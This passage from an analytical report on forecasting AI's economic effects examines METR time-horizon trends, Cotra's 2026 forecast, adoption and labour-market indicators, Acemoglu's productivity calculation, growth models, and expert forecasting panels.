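| March 2025 | Original | 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | Original | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| January 2026 | Enlarged set | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| January 2026 | Original | 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| January 2026 | Enlarged set | 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | New, longer tasks | – | 3.6 months | 10× |

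The doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the tasks. On the original tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens it by 56 days, while changing the tasks shortens it by 20 to 34 days. The figures also don't show a steady acceleration, since November's doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January.

The January update shows that changing the tasks can alter the trend. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering an early point and raising a late one makes the line steeper, though neither system had changed. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

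The data is weakest for long tasks. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. From May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Better data is expensive because timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. If horizons keep doubling every few months, METR will need a new set of longer, more expensive tasks about once a year.

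### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

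Their curves predicted results better than METR's approach did on tasks not used in the fitting, by all twelve measures they tried. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's underlying ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, but the conversion into hours is doubtful and may not hold for longer tasks. A 100-hour task may be hardly more difficult for AI than a 30-hour one, or it may be far more difficult.

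Human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had too few valid human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

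A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it moves the date of any milestone by about four months. An error in the doubling time matters more to a planner because it grows with every year of the forecast. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible cause of such an error, that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, and METR's public data can't rule this out. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the published rate.

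Even a well-measured trend can be extrapolated in more than one way. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable curves that matched the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to early data on several measures and scored their predictions of later data. For METR's horizons, the ECI and a mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep accelerating did about as well. The main test used predictions six months ahead and the longest used twelve, so the results give no reason to prefer any of the curves for the tenth year of a plan.

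### Work that software can't grade

METR's tasks, like most benchmarks, need answers that software can check, and so does much of the training behind recent progress. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that earn a reward, which is easiest to arrange when a program can check the answer. Benchmarks therefore tend to test the kind of work on which developers can train systems most effectively. Epoch AI found some evidence that progress varies with the kind of task. Its fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems on which a system gets only five attempts and no outside tools, and progress there had not accelerated. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

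METR's November update covered work that depends on judgment as well as coding and optimization tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on the coding and optimization tasks. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, and AI fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings can't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

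A broader criticism of the time horizon is that its tasks resemble puzzles more than jobs. Witkin (2026), in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. METR partly agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. It found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it automatically. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

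Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents performed unevenly in the company's own research. Its models did worse on tasks that employees gave them than on METR's original set.

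In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap by converting ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success. The result for the best systems of September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The gap is probably smaller than that. In November, METR measured a 50% horizon of at most 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it should be nearer five hours, or about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the tasks that employees set may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But a 27-fold gap is still the difference between an assistant that needs checking several times an hour and one that can work alone for several hours.

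A ten-year plan depends on whether the gap is stable. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 27-fold gap would be a constant delay of about 17 months, and a planner could move each date later by that amount. METR's earlier work supports this, since it found similar exponential growth in other fields from different starting levels. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that pattern holds, the delay gets longer every year and benchmark trends are little help in predicting when most jobs will change. Naam's finding rests on four months of data from one company, which is not enough to settle whether the gap is stable.

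### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made a forecast in January 2026 that shows how the method performs over a single year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

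Seven weeks later, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

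Both forecasts were about software tasks like those in METR's old set, but METR measured November's figure of up to 27 hours on harder tasks. The figure is close to the January forecast and differs from the March revision by a factor of about four, but it doesn't directly test either. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the old set in late 2025. At METR's own rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would have grown to about 54 hours a year later, twice what METR found. Either the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, or growth on the old set was slower than the published rate. Nobody can tell which, because the old set can't measure horizons that long. Cotra had expected METR to have trouble building tasks that could measure them.

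Even this eleven-month forecast, made by someone who knows the measure well, can't be clearly judged right or wrong, because the measure changed before the forecast came due. The same problem could affect any long contract or law that relies on a number from a benchmark.

Cotra also doubts that the unit means much beyond a few weeks of work. A person debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, so splitting the hour among several people would not help, but a project of several months is usually a collection of smaller jobs. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of AI agents might manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up, so a horizon of a year would add little. Cotra thinks dividing up projects probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

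Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, which is under two years at the November rate and about three and a half at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. Most of a ten-year forecast that extends the trend would therefore project a quantity whose meaning is unclear. Slower growth in compute could also slow the trend before it reaches 2,000 hours.

### Decisions that benchmark trends can support

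Benchmark trends help predict what AI will be able to do six to twelve months ahead, especially in software and mathematics. A company building an AI product can reasonably design for tasks that current systems complete only half the time, because the next models will probably do them more reliably. A ministry can use the same evidence to decide which occupations to study first, starting with those where software can check the work.

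The trends help with much less of what the three example planners have to decide. Neither measure covers share prices, the earnings of ageing chips or the split between wages and profits. A system can also pass every coding test while employers are still working out how to use it.

Long plans can make better use of benchmarks as triggers, which are observable events, chosen in advance, that change the plan. A good trigger would distinguish between the two views of the gap between benchmarks and jobs. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success was about 12 minutes in September 2026. By September 2027 it should reach about two hours if it follows METR's 3.6-month doubling time, or about 40 minutes at the older seven-month rate. A figure near two hours would be a reason for the ministry to bring forward its work on wages and taxes, and one below 40 minutes would be a reason to discount the faster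 benchmark trends. The first model to meet the employee standard in Hong's test could be another trigger.

Such triggers depend on someone continuing to publish the numbers. METR says its list of models is not a complete record of the most capable ones, and Naam found too little comparable data from Anthropic to include the company. Since METR has already changed its tasks twice, a plan should specify which version of the measure it uses and what will replace that version when it saturates.

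## Projecting economic effects from indicators and growth models

Economists use indicators and growth models to study AI's effects on output, wages and profits. Indicators measure what has already happened, such as how many firms use AI or how much workers produce per hour. Growth models calculate what would follow from stated assumptions, for example that AI can do a fifth of all work more cheaply than people. An indicator is wrong when the measurement is bad, but a growth model can be calculated correctly and still give the wrong answer because an assumption was false.

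If AI changes the economy, some indicators should move before others. Firms first adopt the technology, and their staff spend more hours using it. Employers then change whom they hire, and only later do productivity, labour's share of income and GDP respond. The present boom has changed that order because building data centres raises GDP before anyone uses them.

### Adoption and hours of use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses on whether they have recently used AI. In the latest results, 25.0% had, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article on Goldman Sachs's adoption tracker.

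Those expectations have been decent short-range forecasts. In late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were, according to government research covered by TechInformed. The Federal Reserve (2026) also found that adoption in the first half of 2025 matched firms' plans. More recently firms have underestimated adoption, and the 25.0% is 2.3 points above what they predicted.

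Longer trends are harder to measure because the Bureau has changed its question twice in a year. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and then it asked about AI in any business function. Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Anyone who fits a line through the whole series would count the first change of wording as growth, and possibly the second.

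Measured AI adoption also depends on whom a survey counts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that weighting firms by their number of employees raises the 18% to 32%. The weighted figure is more suitable for a company that sells AI by the seat.

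Hours of use give a better idea of how much work has changed than adoption rates do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI let them do 25% more in those hours, their total output would rise by less than 1%. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

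Hours of use will become less informative as AI agents do more work unattended. If a programmer spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all night, this measure records only ten minutes of use.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employers can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people, so AI's effect on jobs should appear first among people starting their careers. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. An occupation is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not employers use it that way.

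*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest update, puts the gap at 19% in June 2026. In payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, employment of young people fell about 11% after November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones, a relative decline of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This simple comparison can't be set against the earlier estimate, which came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. By the simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in eleven months.

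Several details fit an AI explanation. Firms mostly reduced hiring and did not increase dismissals. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

Danish evidence makes that explanation less certain. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found a similar decline among young Danish workers and tested whether firms' use of chatbots explained it. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment. If chatbots had caused the decline, it should have been steeper at workplaces that encouraged their use. But hiring, departures and total employment were no different at those workplaces than at others, including for young workers. Average effects on chatbot users' earnings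 and hours were also close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%.

Both findings could be right. The Danish records stop in December 2024, when AI agents were far weaker, and the American gap has grown since. Comparing adopters with other firms also misses effects that reach both groups. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to automate their work later, or because its customers now do the work themselves with AI. American résumé data do conflict with the Danish result. Junior employment fell sharply at firms that advertised for staff to build generative AI into their work, compared with firms that did not.

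Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Higher interest rates are a weaker alternative explanation. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists argue that rates don't explain why hiring fell more for beginners than for other workers, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. We can therefore be fairly confident that young people in exposed occupations have had a worse job market than their peers, and that AI is a plausible cause of an unknown part of the difference.

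Nothing similar has appeared in total employment. In the Census survey, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their workforce, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Counts of layoffs that employers blame on AI are too erratic to base a forecast on. Lichtenberg reports that such layoffs fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, while AI kept improving.

### Productivity, labour's share and GDP

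US output per hour outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which the Bureau released a month before, had put the increase at 2.1%. The Bureau also revised the quarter's annualized growth rate from 3.6% to 4.9%. Revisions of this size can hide AI's whole effect, which is at most 0.2 percentage points a year in one of the main growth models.

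Averages over several years are steadier. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the recent figure may be a return to normal. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year, which suggests that any gains from AI have not yet spread across the economy.

Labour's share of income is closer to what the finance ministry needs. In the third quarter, workers received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses as pay and benefits, the lowest share in a series that begins in 1947. Over the year, productivity rose 2.4% while hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7%. AI replacing workers would produce this pattern, but so would high profits at chipmakers during a shortage, or firms in any industry raising prices faster than wages. The share had been declining for many years before ChatGPT was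 released. A ministry can see from these figures that the tax base has shifted, but not why, which makes it harder to predict whether the shift will last.

GDP is the most familiar indicator and perhaps the easiest to misread. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from a yearly rate of 3.4% to 4.3%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to the AI build-out, software investment and consumer spending. The first estimate had shown investment in computers rising at a 37.4% yearly rate (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Imported chips offset part of that investment's contribution to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports.

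A data centre adds to GDP while it is under construction, even if nobody later makes money from it. Goldman Sachs estimates that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. If that spending stopped growing, GDP growth would slow even if AI was making firms more productive. Strong GDP growth in 2026 is therefore evidence about the investment boom, but weak evidence about whether AI will raise output in 2036.

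### Acemoglu's calculation, one input at a time

The calculation that most other estimates start from is in Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics by which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) in proportion to that part's size. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the formula in four parts, which in plain words are

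TFP gain ≈ share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of the cost

1. About 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by about 27%, the average from early experiments. Labour makes up about 57% of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 27% × 57% = 15.4%.
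4. The TFP gain is 4.6% × 15.4% = 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu expects GDP to rise somewhat more, by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because firms also invest more.

Each step in the table below changes one input and keeps the earlier changes. Labour's share of the cost stays at 57%. The 40% exposure figure comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and the other changes are illustrative.

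| Change | Exposed | Worth automating | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Exposure doubles | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Firms automate half of exposed tasks | 40% | 50% | 27% | 3.1% | 0.30 |
| Savings rise to 40% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.6% | 0.45 |
| Firms automate 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 7.3% | 0.70 |
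| Exposure rises to 60% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 10.9% | 1.0 |
| Savings rise to 50% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 13.7% | 1.3 |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rival estimates. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, an OECD team, estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, which roughly matches the third and fourth rows. Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points, which covers the rest of the table. These teams used their own data and, in the OECD's case, a more elaborate model, so the rows show only how far the inputs would have to change to give similar results. The total can grow nearly twentyfold without any single input being absurd. The formula is less reliable at the bottom of the table because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes.

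The first two rows differ because Acemoglu and Arnon used the same ratings differently, not because they disagreed about the future of AI. In these ratings, researchers sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. The group where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work had a score of 0.5. Acemoglu read that score as 50% and left those tasks out, because he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Penn Wharton's report, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), used the original definition and counted them at 70%. Together with a smaller difference in weighting, this doubled the estimated share of the economy exposed to AI. Arnon's reading seems better, since it follows what the raters were asked.

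Penn Wharton projects a 1.5% gain by 2035, which is almost the same as the second row, partly by coincidence. Arnon assumes that savings rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, while the share of GDP that AI affects grows from just under 10% to about 15%. Incomplete adoption holds down the 2035 figure, and the gain reaches 3.7% by 2075.

The 23% is probably the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, but both Acemoglu and Arnon apply it to language models. Vision systems often had to be built for one workplace at a time, while one language model can serve millions of firms. The savings estimates are also dated, since Arnon's list includes an experiment in which people wrote with an early version of ChatGPT. Today's systems have far longer time horizons, so they may save a different fraction of the cost and be useful for different tasks.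 Better AI can therefore change three of the four inputs at once.

The formula also omits, among other things, new products, effects on innovation and changes in quality, which Arnon notes could fall. The forum post *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels. This is a strong objection to treating 0.7% as a forecast of everything AI will do, but a weaker one to using it as an estimate of what cheaper office work would contribute with the AI of 2023.

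Executives' expectations provide a rough outside check. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 points a year. That rate is closest to the fourth row, although the executives were probably thinking of output per worker rather than TFP, and they had seen almost no effect so far.

### Adoption lags and slow sectors

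Long-run gains from AI arrive only as fast as firms change how they work. Arnon compares AI with personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, and finds that 40% to 50% of workers typically used a new technology by the end of its first decade, after which growth in adoption slowed sharply. If AI follows this pattern, it adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The effect peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032 and halves by the end of the 2030s.

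Allen puts AI use at 41% of workers three years after ChatGPT's launch, well above where the older technologies would have been at the same stage. This faster adoption may not bring the gains years early, because many workers use AI only lightly and large savings usually require a firm to reorganise a whole process. In Danish workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff, 93% of workers had tried one, but only 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

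Sectors that AI barely affects also hold back growth in total output, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose half of all workers are in a sector where AI raises productivity 10% a year, and the other half are in one where productivity stays the same. Suppose also that people always want the two sectors' products in the same proportions, as a hospital needs both paperwork and nursing. After ten years the fast sector is 2.6 times as productive and needs only 28% of the workers. Total output is up 44%, but growth has slowed from 4.8% in the first year to 2.8% in the tenth, because a growing share of workers is in the sector that isn't improving.

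How much slow sectors drag on growth depends on how customers respond to lower prices. If cheap software leads people to buy much more of it, the fast sector can keep or increase its share of the economy. In Penn Wharton's model, sectors exposed to AI grow faster than the rest, which permanently adds a little under 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. In the OECD model, slow sectors limit the gain. For a ten-year plan, it is safer to assume some drag, at least until robots can do much of the work in construction, care and catering.

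### What explosive growth requires

Some economists think AI could make output grow many times faster than it ever has. Growth of 30% a year, for example, would multiply output by almost 14 in a decade. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions and AI does some of them at no cost, output can rise by at most a factor of 1 / (1 − a), where a is the share of work AI does. Automating half of all work could at most double output, and only once the displaced workers had all moved to the other half. To multiply it by 14, AI would have to take over about 93% of all work, including most physical work.

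Even complete automation isn't enough. Economic growth normally slows when firms add machines without adding workers, because each new machine has fewer people to run it. If machines can do everything, that limit goes away and output grows in line with the stock of machines:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If an economy reinvests a quarter of its output, each dollar of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth is 3.3%. Reaching 30% would take $1.40 of output per dollar of machines, about four times as much. Machines would have to become much cheaper or much more productive, probably because AI was also speeding up research. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly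 replace human labour.

Epoch AI's GATE model combines these assumptions in one simulation. Spending on compute and research improves AI, better AI automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more compute. The model then searches for the investment path that leaves people best off over the long run. One result is that the world should immediately invest about $25 trillion in AI, a fifth of the IMF's figure for world output in 2026 and about 25 times what Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend on AI this year.

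This is implausible as a forecast or as advice. Chipmakers can't meet present orders for memory, and no investor could spend $25 trillion on equipment that factories lack the capacity to make. The simulated investor also knows in advance that enough compute will automate the economy. A real investor has to allow for automation arriving decades late or never, and would spend much less until there was better evidence. GATE is still useful for seeing which assumptions matter, above all how certain the investor is that full automation will come.

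### Matching the evidence to the decision

Official indicators are the most reliable evidence here about what has already happened, but they arrive late and seldom identify a cause. They suit decisions a planner can revisit every year. A software company can use firms' six-month plans to set next year's sales targets. The data-centre firm can watch adoption and hours of use for signs that demand is broadening beyond AI developers, though neither shows what customers will pay for old chips. The ministry can use hiring of young workers in exposed occupations as an early warning and labour's share of income as later confirmation. Rewriting the tax code because of one quarter's labour share would be risky, particularly when the productivity figures behind it can change so much in a month.

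Growth models suit decisions that need a consistent ten-year picture, such as a budget in which output, wages and investment have to add up. The models should supply a range. The ministry could use 0.07 points a year as its low case and 1.3 as its high case, with explosive growth as a separate stress test. The models are less useful to the pension fund, because the gains from a rise in total productivity could go to AI companies, their customers or their workers.

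Planners can't rely on productivity data to identify the best model across most of this range. Acemoglu's estimate and Penn Wharton's differ by less than 0.1 points a year over the decade, which is too little for any productivity series to reveal. Several years of data should reveal growth at the top of Aghion and Bunel's range, because an extra 1.3 points a year is more than the gap in productivity growth between the last two US business cycles. Until then, a planner will learn more from checking the models' inputs, especially the share of exposed work that firms have found worth automating. If a new survey put that share at 50% instead of 23%, the projected gain would more than double, years before official productivity figures could confirm it.

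## Using expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Growth models need inputs that nobody can measure yet, such as the share of office work that firms will find worth automating by 2036. Expert panels can supply estimates, because an organiser can ask for a numerical forecast of anything from test scores to wages, along with a range and a probability.

### From many opinions to one number

Organisers first choose whom to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month for three years. About 60 superforecasters, people with a verified record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave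 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers.

Most experts decline invitations to join forecasting panels. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take a survey on AI's economic effects, and 147 finished it. The survey took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to responses from underrepresented groups.

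Organisers then have to word each question so that people who disagree about AI will later agree on the answer. That can make the question narrower than what a planner wants to know. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed in June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it would still have mattered to a firm that sells AI abroad.

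Panels usually report the median answer because a few extreme replies barely move it. If five people expect growth of 2%, 2%, 2.5%, 3% and 30%, the mean is 7.9% and the median is 2.5%. Medians also tend to be more accurate than individual forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, taking medians improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But a median also hides the 30% forecast, and a planner may need to know that someone well informed expected growth that high.

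Once the outcome is known, organisers can score the forecast. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast's Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, both close to the worst possible. If AI had failed, both would have scored below 0.01.

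The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by forecasting 20% and 0.20 by forecasting 0%. A single score shows little about skill, so organisers average scores over many questions.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2040 and beyond

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be a technology of the century, like electricity (level 8). They gave a 24% chance that it would be a technology of the millennium, like agriculture (level 9), and an 11% chance that it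 would be at level 10, which Silver compares to the rise of humans.

The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The direction of the change is informative, but planners can't convert a rise of a fifth of a level into revenue or taxes.

The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use for very different systems. LEAP defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 performance. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

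Experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel's members. If it does, their median arrival date is 2050, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%). On the same condition, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. That is about 20% overall, so the chance within a ten-year plan starting now is a little under one in five. These products are approximate because they combine medians from two questions. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

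The panel's unconditional median for AGI is later than 2050, so a planner who reads 2050 as that median would expect AGI earlier than the panel does. But the panel also gives AGI nearly a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and a fund or ministry that ignores AGI until 2050 would leave that chance out of its plans.

### What economists expect under three kinds of progress

Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person forecast the US economy overall, then under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

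In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take that person five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not firms use it.

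The table gives the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecasts.

| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 39% | 47% | 14% | – |
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Labour's share of output, 2030 | 55% | 54% | 52% | 54.3% |
| Labour's share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
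| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |

All the groups expected overall growth of about 2.5% a year to 2030. That is higher than most official and private forecasts, which cluster around 2%, but not much different from past growth. The economists' most common explanation was that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity.

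Under rapid progress, the experts as a whole expected growth to rise to around 4% by 2050. The economists expected 3.5% in the late 2040s, and the AI professionals expected 5.3%. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some theorists discuss.

Economists expected larger changes in work. Under rapid progress, they expected the labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from about 62% now to 55% by 2050. Ageing would account for part of the fall, since they expected a rate of 59.2% even under slow progress. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs. Most of the decline would not show up in the unemployment rate, which excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

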